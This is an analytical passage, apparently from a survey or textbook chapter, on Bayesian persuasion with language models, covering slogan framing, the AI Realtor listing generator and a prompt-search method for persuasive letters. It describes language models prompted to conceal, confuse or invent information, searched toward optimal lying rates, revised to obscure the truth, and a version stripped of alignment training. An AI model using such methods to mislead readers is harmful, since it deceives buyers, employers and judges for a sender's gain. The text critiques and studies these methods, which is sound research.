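A sender may also try to change the reader's prior with wording that doesn't depend on the state, such as a slogan. In the framing model of Dütting and colleagues, the sender can choose this wording but not its effect, which depends on the reader's associations and on social norms. How often each message is sent still depends on the true frequencies of the states, but the reader starts from the belief that the wording produced and updates it by Bayes' rule.

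A sender may be able to change the slogan but not the disclosure rule, for instance because of regulation or an earlier commitment. Even a tiny change in the prior can then have a large effect. In a courtroom example, 33 percent of defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor recommends convicting all of the guilty and half of the innocent. (The paper's description swaps the two groups, but its numbers fit this version.) A judge with a prior of 33 percent puts the probability of guilt at 49.6 percent after a recommendation to convict, and acquits everyone. If the prosecutor's wording raises the prior to one in three, the judge follows every recommendation and convicts about two-thirds of the defendants.

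The belief after each message changes gradually with the prior, but the reader's action switches at a single point, so the sender's payoff can jump. Dütting and colleagues prove that if at least one message can occur in every state, the payoff almost always has a jump somewhere. A designer who picks the slogan that looks best under estimated beliefs can therefore lose most of the payoff through a small error in the estimate.

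Finding the best slogan for a fixed rule is also NP-hard, even if the designer knows exactly what belief each slogan produces and can produce any belief. The slogan sets a single prior for all the messages in the rule. A prior that makes one message persuasive may make another useless, so the designer has to choose which combination of messages should work. The proof shows that this includes the problem of finding a large set of points in a network with no two directly connected. A designer can try every slogan on a short list, but a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word slogans.

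### Choosing the slogan and the rule together

If the designer can adjust the rule to suit each slogan, the best achievable payoff no longer jumps. In the last column of the table above, for example, the seller can respond to a slightly more pessimistic buyer by using the phrase for slightly fewer of the worst homes. This doesn't protect a seller who applies the optimal rule for a mistaken belief, so the rule still needs a margin. Dütting and colleagues show that with a margin, the loss is at most proportional to the error in the estimated belief.

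Framing can also let the sender persuade more often than disclosure alone allows. Suppose a slogan raised the buyer's belief that a home is of the best kind from 0.2 to 0.2625 and lowered the belief that it is of the worst kind from 0.3 to 0.2375. Visiting a random home would then seem just worthwhile, so the seller could reveal nothing and get visits to every home. If buyers' prior beliefs are accurate, no disclosure rule can achieve a visit rate above 0.875. Buyers influenced by the slogan would lose 0.25 per home on average without realising it, because their posteriors would average to the belief set by the slogan instead of the true frequencies.

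The same trick solves the whole problem if wording can produce any belief and the sender cares only about what the reader does. A real slogan can produce only some beliefs, and the paper gives an algorithm for that case. It relies on the frequencies in a modest random sample being close enough to any given belief. The algorithm goes through every belief whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n and checks whether some wording can produce it. If so, it finds the best rule for that belief with a linear program. It then keeps the best result across all these beliefs. Following the resulting recommendations may lower the reader's payoff by up to ε.

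The running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial in the problem size but much more slowly than an exponential. The algorithm isn't practical for most problems. With two actions and ε = 0.1, n is 278, so four states require up to 3.7 million linear programs and ten states require more than 10¹⁶. Whether the exact joint problem is NP-hard is still open.

### The advertising experiment

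Dütting and colleagues tested joint optimisation on an imaginary outdoor brand called Himalaya, which wants to sell a new outerwear line to fashion-conscious shoppers. The products are either chic or functional, and either durable or not. The wording consists of a slogan and a short product description. The signal is an advertisement with a discount, an advertisement without one, or no advertisement.

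| Kind of product | True share | Shopper's gain at full price | Brand's gain at full price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chic, durable | 0.225 | +6 | 8 |
| Chic, not durable | 0.125 | +4 | 7 |
| Functional, durable | 0.5 | −50 | 6.5 |
| Functional, not durable | 0.15 | −65 | 6 |

With these payoffs, framing could more than double the brand's earnings. If shoppers know the true shares and can't get a discount the brand hasn't offered, the brand's best rule earns it about 2.9 per product. If the wording could convince them that everything was chic and durable, they would buy everything at full price, and the brand would earn about 6.8 per product. The paper says the ideal belief is concentrated on functional, durable products, but this contradicts its own payoffs.

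The researchers first checked how well language models could estimate the belief produced by a text. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 Patagonia's slogan and jacket description and asked them to answer as a member of the target group. They collected ten sets of probabilities for the four kinds of product from each model. They asked for explicit numbers because earlier work had found these more reliable than the probabilities a model assigns to possible answer tokens.

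For comparison, 55 people recruited through the survey platform Prolific said which of two kinds of product was more likely from the target shopper's point of view. They judged pairs because people often struggle to give four probabilities that add up to one. A Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn such comparisons into scores, then combined their answers into a single distribution. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to this distribution. Claude's differed more but ranked the four kinds in the same order. The brand's best payoff was similar under all three sets of beliefs.

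This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparisons don't measure how confident people are. If every participant thought that one kind was slightly more likely than another, say 26 percent against 24, the Bradley–Terry model would give the first kind nearly all the weight. The distribution partly reflects how much the participants agree, so a close match with GPT-5.2's probabilities could be a coincidence. The evidence also covers only one text, while the optimisation relies on predicting how beliefs change from one text to another.

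The optimisation started from Patagonia's text and repeated four steps:

1. A language model writes a slogan of at most 10 words and a description of at most 100.
2. GPT-5.2 estimates the belief that the text would produce in the target shopper.
3. A linear program finds the best discount rule for that belief and the brand's payoff.
4. Another language model scores the text's factual accuracy as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the program multiplies the payoff by this score.

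The writing model then received the score, the estimated belief with the reasons for it, the change since the previous round and the best text so far. The researchers ran the loop once with GPT-5.2 as the writer and once with Claude. Both improved on the starting text. Claude made larger changes between rounds than GPT-5.2 and scored higher, with the slogan "City Sharp. Mountain Ready." GPT-5.2 ended with "Where style meets substance."

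The researchers didn't show either text to human shoppers, so the gains are in a payoff calculated from GPT-5.2's estimates. Patagonia's text was also easy to improve on, since the company wrote it for different customers, as the researchers acknowledge.

The accuracy check did little to keep the wording in line with the products. The model doing the check had instructions to be generous and to allow omissions and subjective claims such as "stylish". In the experiment's figures, 65 percent of the line is functional and not chic, and a shopper who pays full price for one of those products loses at least 50. Yet both winning texts describe the whole line as stylish. The check could catch an invented award but not a misleading impression of most of the products.

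## Building a generator that selects features before it writes

In the Himalaya experiment, a language model wrote the text first and another estimated its effect afterwards. AI Realtor, the listing generator by Wu and colleagues, works in the opposite order. It scores the features of a home, selects which ones to emphasise, and then prompts a language model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write the listing. Human readers judged the listings.

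### Learning which features a home supports

Wu and colleagues collected more than 50,000 listings from the property site Zillow. Each one contains recorded attributes, such as price and floor area, and a description by a realtor. The selling points appear only in the descriptions, in countless different wordings. AI Realtor learns to predict them from the attributes in four steps:

1. A language model extracts attractive phrases from the descriptions and strips out numbers and adjectives, so "newly renovated kitchen" becomes "kitchen".
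2. A language model sorts more than 1,000 of these keywords into a hierarchy of features, such as storage, lighting and public transport, and human annotators check the result.
3. For each listing and feature, a language model answers yes or no to whether the description mentions that feature.
4. A neural network learns to predict these answers from the attributes.

The network gives each home x a score sⱼ(x) between 0 and 1 for every feature j. Wu and colleagues found that the network's yes-or-no predictions were right 69 percent of the time on listings outside the training data. Always guessing the more common answer for each feature would be right 54 percent of the time, and asking a language model directly was right about 59 percent of the time. Some error is unavoidable, because people disagree about features such as style. In a check of 636 samples, the language model agreed with human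 annotators about 60 percent of the time, roughly as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

The system then keeps the features with a score of at least 0.5:

S₁(x) = { j : sⱼ(x) ≥ 0.5 }

The labels in step 3 record what realtors wrote, so the score is closer to the probability that a realtor would mention the feature for such a home. The paper instead interprets it as the intensity of the feature or the probability that the home has it. Realtors leave out some true features and mention some doubtful ones, and the network learns both patterns from the labels.

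The scores therefore estimate the signaling scheme realtors already use, and the threshold changes that scheme. Suppose half of all homes score 0.6 for natural light and half score 0.4. When realtors write the listings, a reader who sees "natural light" should believe with probability 0.6 that the home is one of the higher-scoring ones. If AI Realtor's listings follow the threshold exactly, they mention natural light for every higher-scoring home and no others, so the phrase identifies those homes with certainty. A reader used to realtors' listings would learn less from the phrase than they could.

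### Adjusting the list to the buyer

Before reading any descriptions, each participant in the experiment answers questions from a language model playing a realtor and rates how important each feature is. The system adds this rating, rⱼ, to the score:

S₂(x) = { j : sⱼ(x) + c(rⱼ − r₀) ≥ 0.5 }

Here r₀ is a neutral rating and c sets how much the buyer's preferences count. An invented example is a two-bedroom condo, with ratings from 1 to 5, r₀ = 3 and c = 0.1.

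| Feature | Score | In S₁? | Buyer's rating | Adjusted score | In S₂? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural light | 0.72 | Yes | 3 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Public transport | 0.64 | Yes | 1 | 0.44 | No |
| Updated kitchen | 0.55 | Yes | 3 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Storage | 0.45 | No | 5 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Outdoor space | 0.30 | No | 4 | 0.40 | No |

Dropping public transport for a buyer who doesn't care about it makes sense. Adding storage is harder to defend, because the condo has the same amount of storage whether or not the buyer wants it. In effect, the formula lowers the threshold to 0.3 for a feature the buyer rates 5 and raises it to 0.7 for one the buyer rates 1. If storage scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the homes that qualify for a storage claim have an average score of 0.65 for buyers who rate storage 5 and 0.85 for buyers who rate it 1. The buyers who care most about a feature therefore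 get the weakest evidence for it. A buyer who knew the formula would allow for this, but the listing doesn't disclose the formula.

### Finding what is rare nearby

The third list contains features that are unusual for the area:

S₃(x) = { j in S₁(x) : sⱼ(x) is in the top β of scores among comparable homes }

A search engine retrieves the ten listings with the most similar features, and the system also ranks the home within its neighbourhood, its zip code and Chicago as a whole. Suppose β is 10 percent and the condo is in an old neighbourhood where few kitchens are new. The condo scores higher than 60 percent of nearby homes for natural light, 40 percent for public transport and 92 percent for an updated kitchen. Only the kitchen qualifies, although its score is the lowest of the three. Storage can't qualify, however rare it is, because it isn't in S₁.

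The idea of highlighting surprising features comes from marketing research, which found that they entertain buyers and leave a deeper impression. Guo and Spiess's method similarly reports whatever is most surprising about a home, but AI Realtor looks only for unusual strengths. Their sender wants the reader to judge the home accurately, so it would also report an unusual weakness, such as a missing garage.

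Ten listings are also a small sample for judging whether a feature is rare. An ordinary home has about a one-in-eleven chance of scoring higher than ten similar homes on any given feature. If 22 of its features pass the threshold, it will score highest on about two of them by luck.

### What goes into the prompt

The writing model receives all the recorded attributes, the buyer's preferences, the features to highlight and the local rankings. Its instructions are to write one persuasive paragraph that says which features stand out locally or match the buyer's preferences. For the condo, the model would emphasise light, storage and the kitchen, and probably add that new kitchens are unusual in the neighbourhood.

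The model sees the full record and isn't instructed to leave anything out, so it can still mention public transport. The three lists therefore determine what the model emphasizes but don't limit what it discloses. This differs greatly from the optimal rule for the four kinds of home, where one extra detail such as "new kitchen" was enough to lose many of the visits.

### What the participants preferred

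Wu and colleagues recruited about 100 people through Prolific, all living in Illinois and familiar with Chicago's housing market. Each compared ten pairs of descriptions, drawn from a pool of about 1,000 listings. Participants saw the photographs and basic facts of a home, then two descriptions of it without knowing who or what had written them. They chose the one they preferred and said by how much and why. Some pairs tested attention with two nearly identical descriptions, and others contained an engaging human description and a deliberately dull one by a language model.

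The paper summarises the choices with Elo ratings, a system from chess. If one source of descriptions has a rating of e₁ and another has e₀, the first should win with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((e₀ − e₁)/400)).

| Source of the description | Elo rating | Implied win rate against realtors |
|---|---|---|
| Full AI Realtor | 1318 | 89% |
| AI Realtor with only the feature scores | 1151 | 76% |
| GPT-4o with all the attributes | 1052 | 65% |
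| Human realtors | 947 | – |

The realtors' descriptions came from Zillow, so the realtors didn't know the participants' preferences. The version that scored 1151 didn't use those preferences either, which makes it the fairer comparison. Wu and colleagues also tested a model fine-tuned on human listings, a version of AI Realtor without the local rankings, and versions that used the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The GPT-4o-mini versions did worse than those using GPT-4o.

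Fluency alone probably doesn't explain the full system's lead, because AI Realtor still won 83 percent of comparisons against realtors' descriptions that GPT-4o had polished. Those descriptions weren't personalised, however, so the test doesn't show how much of the lead comes from better feature selection and how much from knowing what the buyer wants.

### Why 89 percent and 70 percent can both appear

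The 371-point Elo gap between AI Realtor and human realtors implies a win rate of 89 percent. Wu and colleagues report a win rate of 70 percent, which would correspond to a gap of only 147 points. The paper doesn't reconcile the two figures, and neither does *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation by one of the paper's two lead authors that includes the study as a chapter.

The two figures most likely differ because they measure different things. The 70 percent appears to be a direct count of AI Realtor's wins over the realtors, while the Elo ratings combine results against all opponents. The ratings can therefore fit most pairings well and still be far off for one. Suppose eight sources each face every other equally often. If AI Realtor beats the realtors 19 percentage points less often than the ratings predict, it can still end up with the same total by beating the other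 six only about 3 points more often than predicted.

Chance may also play a part. About 1,000 comparisons had to cover at least seven sources, which form 21 pairs. Split evenly, that is fewer than 50 comparisons per pair, so a 70 percent win rate would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, too small to reach the 89 percent implied by the ratings. Uncertainty in the ratings doesn't seem large enough either. In the paper's convergence check, the ratings stayed within 30 points of their final values, and moving each of the two ratings 30 points toward the other would still imply a win rate of 86 percent.

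The test with polished descriptions makes the 70 percent figure harder to interpret. If AI Realtor beats the original descriptions 70 percent of the time and the polished ones 83 percent, then either polishing made the descriptions less appealing or the two samples differed. An 89 percent win rate against the originals would fit the 83 percent figure better.

Outsiders can't recompute the ratings because Wu and colleagues leave the ratings file out of their public code for privacy reasons. They supply synthetic ratings so that others can test the plotting program. They also offer a licensed dataset of participants' preferences, which might let someone count the wins directly. Until someone does, 70 percent is the safer figure for the comparison with realtors, and the Elo ratings are better read as a ranking.

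### How much of the theory is at work

The first version of the paper, *Grounded Persuasive Language Generation for Automated Marketing* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), made strong claims for the theory. It offered a "micro-foundation" of marketing, described the result as "superhuman persuasion" and proposed that the language model approximately solves an optimisation problem:

L* = argmax Pr(L | prompt, features, preferences) ≈ argmax U(L)

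The left side of the equation is the text L that the model is most likely to write, and the right side is the factually correct text that this buyer would find most persuasive. The experiment doesn't establish this hypothesis, because beating a few other descriptions doesn't show that a text is close to the best possible one, and nothing in the system measures U. The first version of the paper treated the experiment as good support, but the later version, which Wu and colleagues published at the ACM conference CAIS in 2026, describes the equation only as a "design abstraction".

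The table compares what the system uses with what a persuasion problem would require.

| Part of the problem | AI Realtor | Bayesian persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| State and signals | Recorded attributes and selling points | The same |
| Link between them | Predicted from realtors' habits | Chosen to raise the sender's payoff |
| Cutoff for using a feature | Score of 0.5 | Depends on what the reader loses by acting |
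| Reader's payoff | Importance ratings for features | A value for each action in each state |
| Reader's beliefs | Distribution of scores among other listings | A prior, and a posterior after each message |
| Check that the reader will act | None | Obedience constraint |

Only the first row carries over unchanged. Separating attributes from features is useful because it gives the designer a list to inspect before any text exists. The 0.5 cutoff is a classification convention, which the first version called a simple heuristic. The personalisation formula is also a heuristic, and the preference for rare features comes from marketing research. Wu and colleagues say they left out the rest of the theory because they had no concrete utility function for buyers and no model of buyers' behaviour.

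The paper's prior is that a buyer who knows nothing about a particular home expects each feature to have its average score across the market. Marketing is supposed to move that expectation towards the home's actual score. Because of Bayes plausibility, however, emphasising just the strengths raises expectations on average only if buyers fail to notice what a listing omits. AI Realtor doesn't calculate what buyers would conclude from an omission.

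The ablations, which compare the system with versions that lack some of its parts, can't show that the theory helped. Adding the feature scores, the step most closely connected to signaling, raised plain GPT-4o's rating by 99 points. But the paper describes plain GPT-4o as "on par" with realtors despite a 105-point gap between them, and by that standard a 99-point gain is too small to count as a clear difference. Adding personalisation and local rarity raised the rating by another 167 points, so most of the gain came from the parts least connected to Bayesian persuasion.

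Even that gain may come simply from telling the model what the buyer wants. The full system's prompt includes the buyer's preferences, and the listed baselines don't include plain GPT-4o with those preferences. To test the selection rule, the researchers could keep the prompt and the number of highlighted features the same and change only how the system picks them, for example at random from those above the threshold. A test of the theory would also need a version that picks features by their expected effect on the buyer's decision.

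### Preferring a description is different from visiting a home

In the persuasion model, the sender's payoff depends on what the reader does. The participants chose between two descriptions of the same home but didn't decide whether to visit or buy it, so their choices may be weak evidence about visits. If each participant would have made the same decision about visiting after reading either description, AI Realtor could win 70 percent of the comparisons without increasing visits.

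The two measures can even give opposite rankings. In the four-home example, a buyer would probably prefer a listing that states both attributes, although full disclosure brings less than half as many visits as the seller's best rule. A contest between descriptions may therefore favour informative writing over the vague phrases that are optimal for a seller under the theory.

Some participants' comments suggest that they did value information. One rejected a realtor's description because it lacked the home's size and location, even though the basic facts were already on the screen. Others commented on style. One disliked a human-written description in capital letters because it felt like "getting yelled at". These are good reasons to prefer a text, but the capital letters probably wouldn't change many people's minds about a $450,000 condo.

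The photographs and basic facts also limited the test, because they showed readers much of the state, and the theory is about what readers conclude when they can't see it. An experiment closer to the theory would show each participant a single description, hide the attributes that the generator may withhold, and ask whether they would book a viewing. It would need both good and bad homes, because a disclosure rule works by determining which homes readers treat alike.

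### What the factual checks cover

Wu and colleagues checked four attributes that a description has to state exactly: the price, the floor area, and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. GPT-4o extracted the values from each description, and a program compared them with the record. The score is

correct attributes ÷ attributes mentioned.

A second score, from 0 to 10, allows approximate matches for the address and for a list of selling points from Zillow, such as "lake views".

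AI Realtor did better than the realtors on the exact attributes, partly because realtors round numbers, and the check counted "nearly 2,000" square feet as wrong for a home of 1,828. Wu and colleagues concede that such rounding may not count as hallucination. Human evaluators ranked the systems much as GPT-4o did on the exact attributes but differed from it on the approximate ones. They rated AI Realtor about the same as the realtors on the approximate attributes and on how trustworthy the descriptions felt.

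These checks show that the model copies numbers reliably, but they don't cover most of what makes a listing persuasive. Leaving out an attribute doesn't lower the score, because only the attributes a description mentions are counted. Under the instructions for approximate matching, a description passes if it gets a significant share of the true selling points right, so one that also mentions a nonexistent view might still pass. The checks also don't cover claims about rarity, which are the system's own contribution.

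### Where the descriptions failed

AI Realtor made one such claim about a $490,000 condo, placing it "among the top 2% for amenities in Chicago". A participant called this "nonsense" and preferred the realtor's description. The reaction is reasonable given how the system calculates its scores. The ranking presumably means that the condo's amenities score was higher than that of 98 percent of listings in the city. But the score predicts whether a realtor would mention amenities, not how many the condo has or how good they are.

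In another case, a participant preferred a description that called a condo's built-in cabinets and extra storage "a rarity in similarly priced listings". Both descriptions mentioned the storage, but the preferred one added information about other homes. In the theory's terms, it changed what the reader believed about the alternatives. This can help a buyer if the comparison is correct, but the buyer can't easily check it.

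Personalisation caused a different problem. One listing described a condo as "perfectly situated for a single mother", apparently repeating the participant's profile, and its neighbourhood as known for "top-tier safety". The participant preferred plain GPT-4o's version because it got to the point faster. The wording could also create legal trouble, since US fair-housing law restricts advertisements that indicate a preference based on family status. Yang lists filters for legal compliance in housing as a next step.

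Participants also disagreed about how long the descriptions should be and whether they should use evocative language or plainly list the amenities. The importance ratings cover the features of a home, so the system doesn't learn from them which style a buyer prefers.

### Predicting the participants' choices

Wu and colleagues also tested whether a simulated reader could replace the participants. They gave GPT-4o-mini a participant's profile and some of that person's earlier choices, with the reasons for them. The model then scored each description in a new pair from 0 to 100, and the description with the higher score counted as its prediction of the participant's choice. It was right 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and did better than guessing for 79.2 percent of participants.

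That is a weak result. If AI Realtor wins 70 percent of its comparisons with realtors, a rule that always picks AI Realtor would be right in 70 percent of those pairs. The simulation also covered other pairs, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a useful simulated reader should at least beat that rule.

More than half of the errors, 56.1 percent, had no clear explanation. Among the others, 25.3 percent involved preferences that the participant hadn't stated beforehand or that contradicted the stated ones, and 12.3 percent came from the model's bias toward longer descriptions. In another 19.8 percent, the participant had voted confidently for one description, but their comments suggested that the two were about equally good. Better simulation can't reduce these last errors much, because the choice may have been close to arbitrary. Wu and colleagues conclude that simulated readers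 may help with early diagnosis but are too inaccurate to replace human evaluation.

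## Searching over prompts for a disclosure rule

Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion, the method of Li and colleagues, checks what a reader does after reading a message, which AI Realtor does not do for its listings. One language model writes the message, and another reads it and acts. A solver searches for the writing instructions that give the sender the highest payoff when the reader also adapts. In one test, the sender writes recommendation letters, and the best rule is to recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones.

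### A writing style as a strategy

Most of the sender's prompt is fixed. It explains the problem, tells the model to act as a senior professor, gives the share of strong students as about a third, and allows the professor to conceal, confuse or invent information. A student profile follows, with grades and work experience written by a language model. The solver controls only the writing style, a category and a word such as "Tone: positive" or "Specificity: detailed". The employer's prompt has a similar slot for a decision style, such as "Decision Threshold: strict".

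Each writing style gives the model a different signaling scheme. None of the styles includes an instruction to recommend half of the weak students, so the solver has to test each style to measure how often it leads to a recommendation.

The search method comes from *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024). It adapts an algorithm that starts with a few strategies for each player, finds an equilibrium mix of them, adds a better reply for each player, and repeats. In the adapted version, a strategy is an instruction in the prompt, and a language model proposes new ones. In a fruit-trading game, the search started with "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any", and added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic".

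### One round with the recommendation letter

The following simplified round uses invented numbers. Suppose the pool contains only a neutral tone, and the solver's target is for the employer to hire 60 percent of students. The model writes letters in this tone for a sample of students, recommending all of the strong students and 10 percent of the weak ones.

The solver checks whether the hiring rate would reach the target if the employer followed every recommendation. It also checks whether the employer would do at least as well by following the recommendations as by hiring nobody. The neutral tone fails the first check because only 40 percent of students would be hired.

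The solver then asks a language model for styles that might do better. Li and colleagues show the model the best styles so far, with their scores, and ask for eight more. Suppose the best new style, high praise, recommends all the strong students and 90 percent of the weak ones. It passes the first check and fails the second, but a mix of the two styles passes both.

| Style | Weak students recommended | Hiring rate minus the 0.6 target | Employer's gain from following |
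|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 10% | −0.20 | +0.27 |
| High praise | 90% | +0.33 | −0.27 |
| 56% neutral, 44% high praise | 45% | +0.03 | +0.03 |

The solver can now raise the target. With an even split between the styles, the letters recommend half of the weak students, the hiring rate is two-thirds and the employer breaks even. No higher target can pass both checks. The search ends when the model's proposals for both players are already in the pool.

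This mix works only if the employer can't tell the two styles apart. With an even split, a recommended student is strong with probability 0.83 if the letter is neutral and 0.36 if it is full of praise. An employer who notices the tone will follow only the neutral recommendations, so the hiring rate will fall to 20 percent. When readers see the full text, the solver therefore needs either one style that recommends about half of the weak students or several styles that readers can't tell apart.

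### Commitment and obedience in words

Li and colleagues represent commitment by putting the professor's writing styles, with the probability of each, into the employer's prompt. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, the sender instead announces the disclosure rule during the conversation.

The employer learns less from the list of styles than the theory requires, because "positive tone, 30 percent" doesn't show how often strong and weak students get such a letter. The letters may not even have the stated style. Gemp and colleagues had Google's PaLM 2 write trading messages in one of three tones and then identify the tone from the message. It chose the correct tone 43 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Newer models follow such instructions better than PaLM 2, which dates from 2023, but the employer would still have to guess how often weak students get letters in each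 tone.

To encourage obedience, Li and colleagues lower the sender's score when the reader would gain by ignoring the recommendation. Computing this penalty exactly would require a sum over every possible student and action, so they estimate it from the current student and one alternative action. A language model chooses that action by predicting what the reader would do.

These estimates have to include both the employer's gains and losses, because they cancel out under the best rule. A penalty that counted only the losses would discourage every recommendation of a weak student and push the professor towards full honesty.

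Two further steps change the letters themselves. In one version of the experiment, a language model scores how strongly each letter supports the student, from 0 to 1, and the system rounds the score to 0 or 1. This reduces the letters to the two signals of the textbook problem and removes differences in tone. In the other step, a language model rates how well each draft obscures the truth, and the writing model revises the draft over three rounds. This is meant to counter the writing model's tendency to avoid hiding information.

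### Results when the players meet once

Li and colleagues also tested Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example and a problem about police patrols. In the courtroom example, a language model invents three pieces of evidence for each case, one that proves guilt or innocence and two that are ambiguous. The prosecutor decides how to present them.

In the patrol problem, the police have officers on two of three miles of road and want drivers to obey the speed limit on as many miles as possible. Suppose speeding on a mile is worth 8 to a driver and the fine is 10. A driver who knows nothing about the patrols expects a fine of 6.7 per mile, so he speeds everywhere. If the police tell the truth, drivers slow down on the two patrolled miles. The police do best by also announcing a patrol on the third mile half of the time. An announcement is then true 80 percent of the time, so the expected fine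 is 8, equal to the value of speeding, and drivers obey on five-sixths of the road.

Li and colleagues measure honesty (how often the sender accurately describes a favourable state) and lying (how often it misdescribes an unfavourable one). The theory gives an optimal rate for each.

| Problem | Honesty | Lying |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation letter | 100% of strong students | 50% of weak students |
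| Courtroom | 100% of guilty defendants | 43% of innocent defendants |
| Patrols, with the payoffs above | 100% of patrolled miles | 50% of unpatrolled miles |

Over 20 runs, the method learned to be accurate about the favourable states and to lie about some of the others. Honesty reached its optimum both with two signals and with free text, but overall performance was slightly worse with free text. The lying rate is a better test of strategy than honesty, which is weak evidence because a professor who never lied would also describe every strong student as strong.

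The two-signal version came fairly close to an equilibrium. Li and colleagues measure the remaining distance by exploitability, which is how much the players could gain by switching to their best replies, and it fell to about 0.1 after ten rounds. If that figure is in the same units as the payoffs in the letter problem, it is large enough to matter. For example, an employer who follows every recommendation loses 0.1 on average when the professor recommends 65 percent of the weak students. An employer who realised this would stop hiring, leaving the professor with nothing. The true gap may be larger, since the search can measure only the gains from replies it has found.

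A free-text letter from a language model could easily contain signs that it is false, so a lying rate above 50 percent might be optimal. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Ederer and Min, 2022) studies a reader who sometimes recognises a lie. It finds that the sender lies more as detection becomes more likely, and that neither side's payoff changes as long as detection is rare enough. For example, if the employer spots one false letter in five, the professor should recommend 62.5 percent of the weak students. The employer then still believes the letters for half of the weak students, and the hiring rate stays at two-thirds.

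One of the published court filings seems to reveal that the defendant, Emily Carter, is innocent, because it includes GPS data placing her far from the crime scene. According to the paper, the prosecutor plays this down and suggests that Carter could have left a party briefly. But each case contains only one decisive piece of evidence, so a judge who knew how the cases were made would acquit after reading about the GPS data. If the filing persuades the judge to convict, it does so because the judge misreads the evidence, which the theory rules out.

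Letting a language model invent the cases can also distort the prior. The paper describes one published patrol plan in which none of the three roads has an officer, although the prompt says that two do.

The 2026 version of the paper, for the machine-learning conference ICML, includes "diplomacy with press" among its scenarios and no longer mentions the courtroom in its abstract. Diplomacy is a board game about alliances, and "press" means the messages that players send each other. The game tests language more demandingly than the letters do, but it has no simple optimal rule to compare results with, and its rules don't bind players to what they say.

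### When the same players meet again

In the repeated version, the same professor and employer meet five times and remember what happened. One fixed style is no longer enough, so the solver searches for short programs that choose a style based on the history. One program for the professor chooses high praise after two rewards in a row if the average reward is above 0.5. One for the employer becomes strict after two losses in a row if the average reward is negative.

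The professor starts out mostly honest and then learns that lying is advantageous. The employer retaliates when the lies become too frequent, and the rate of lying rises and falls several times before settling at a fairly low level. Li and colleagues compare this to bargaining, because an employer who dislikes the professor's rule can ignore the letters until both are worse off. In the basic model, the reader meets the sender only once and has no reason to retaliate.

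These results are harder to interpret than the one-shot results. Performance was noticeably lower, and there is no known optimum to compare it with. Some of the published programs also have faults. One program for the patrol problem adds random patrols, speeding decisions and rewards to the history after choosing each style, so its later choices depend partly on events that never happened.

### Why telling the reader the rule made little difference

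Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system in the one-shot, free-text version. Removing the obedience penalty changed lying substantially. Removing the description of the professor's styles from the employer's prompt had little effect, as did removing the revisions that obscure the truth.

The result for commitment is surprising, because the best rule should fail when the professor can't commit to it and the letters are cheap talk. Li and colleagues suggest that the professor's need for a good reputation replaces commitment, but the employer's prompt includes a history of letters only in the repeated version.

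The obedience penalty is a more likely explanation. It lowers the score of any style that recommends too many weak students, whether or not the employer knows the professor's habits, so the solver keeps the professor credible even without the commitment text. Removing both the penalty and the text would test this by showing whether lying rises. The text may also never have mattered much, because a list of styles gives so little information about how the professor treats weak students. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that a deployed generator can do without commitment, since a real sender has no such penalty unless someone imposes it.

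### The effect of honesty training

In the two-signal version, honesty rose, fell and then rose again during the search. Li and colleagues thought the model's alignment training, which teaches it to be honest and fair among other things, might be counteracting the search. The professor and the employer could also have been repeatedly adapting to each other's strategies.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with an "unaligned" Llama model, which its makers had modified to remove alignment training. The swings disappeared, but honesty no longer always reached 100 percent. They conclude that alignment training caused the swings and also helped the professor reach full honesty about strong students.

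This could well be right, but the comparison changes more than the alignment training. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, while the unaligned model is a variant of the earlier Llama 3. The paper's link for the main model also leads to Meta's base release instead of the version trained to follow instructions, so it isn't clear how much alignment training that model had. A cleaner test would compare the same model before and after alignment training.

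The finding still matters for design because a language model may fail to follow some rules however the prompt describes the payoffs, whereas a sender in a theoretical model chooses whichever rule has the highest payoff. This makes no difference when the optimal rule requires an honest letter, as it does for strong students. When the rule requires a false letter, the language model may refuse, or write one so hesitant that it reveals the student is weak.

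### What the equilibrium guarantee assumes

Li and colleagues prove that in one-shot problems their method returns an approximate Bayes correlated equilibrium. For a single reader, this is a rule whose recommendations the reader can follow while losing at most a small amount ε. The guarantee doesn't ensure a near-optimal payoff, because a professor who told the truth about everyone would also satisfy it and would get only half of the best possible payoff.

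The claim that the rule is also best for the sender depends on *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023), which turns the search for the best equilibrium into a contest between a player who picks the rule and an opponent who looks for a profitable way to disobey it. The two checks in the example above are a simple form of this contest. The paper assumes that the sender can commit and that the players remember what they have seen and done, and it works mainly with a fixed list of possible actions.

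A search over prompts can't meet all of these conditions. The list of styles keeps growing, and the solver can't be sure of finding the best reply because it relies on a language model's suggestions. Gemp and colleagues acknowledge that a finite search can never fully explore "the infinite landscape of language". The search also stops when the model repeats itself, which can happen because the model can't generate new styles. At best, the result is an equilibrium among the styles the model suggested.

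The proof in the 2025 version also contains an error. Its formula gives the obedience condition a separate weight for each state and lets the opponent choose the weights. The opponent could put all the weight on weak students and so rule out recommending any of them, which would limit the professor's payoff to 1/3. Applying one weight to the whole sum, as Zhang and colleagues do, would repair the proof because gains from strong students could then offset losses from weak ones.

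### The cost of the search

With ten styles for each player, the solver has to evaluate 100 pairs. Estimating a hiring rate to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 students per pair, or 10,000 hiring decisions in total. The solver can reuse letters across employer styles, but it still needs 1,000 letters, each of which goes through three rounds of revision. Adding one more style for each player adds 21 pairs. The solver also makes model calls to predict the employer's actions and to test proposals that it then rejects.

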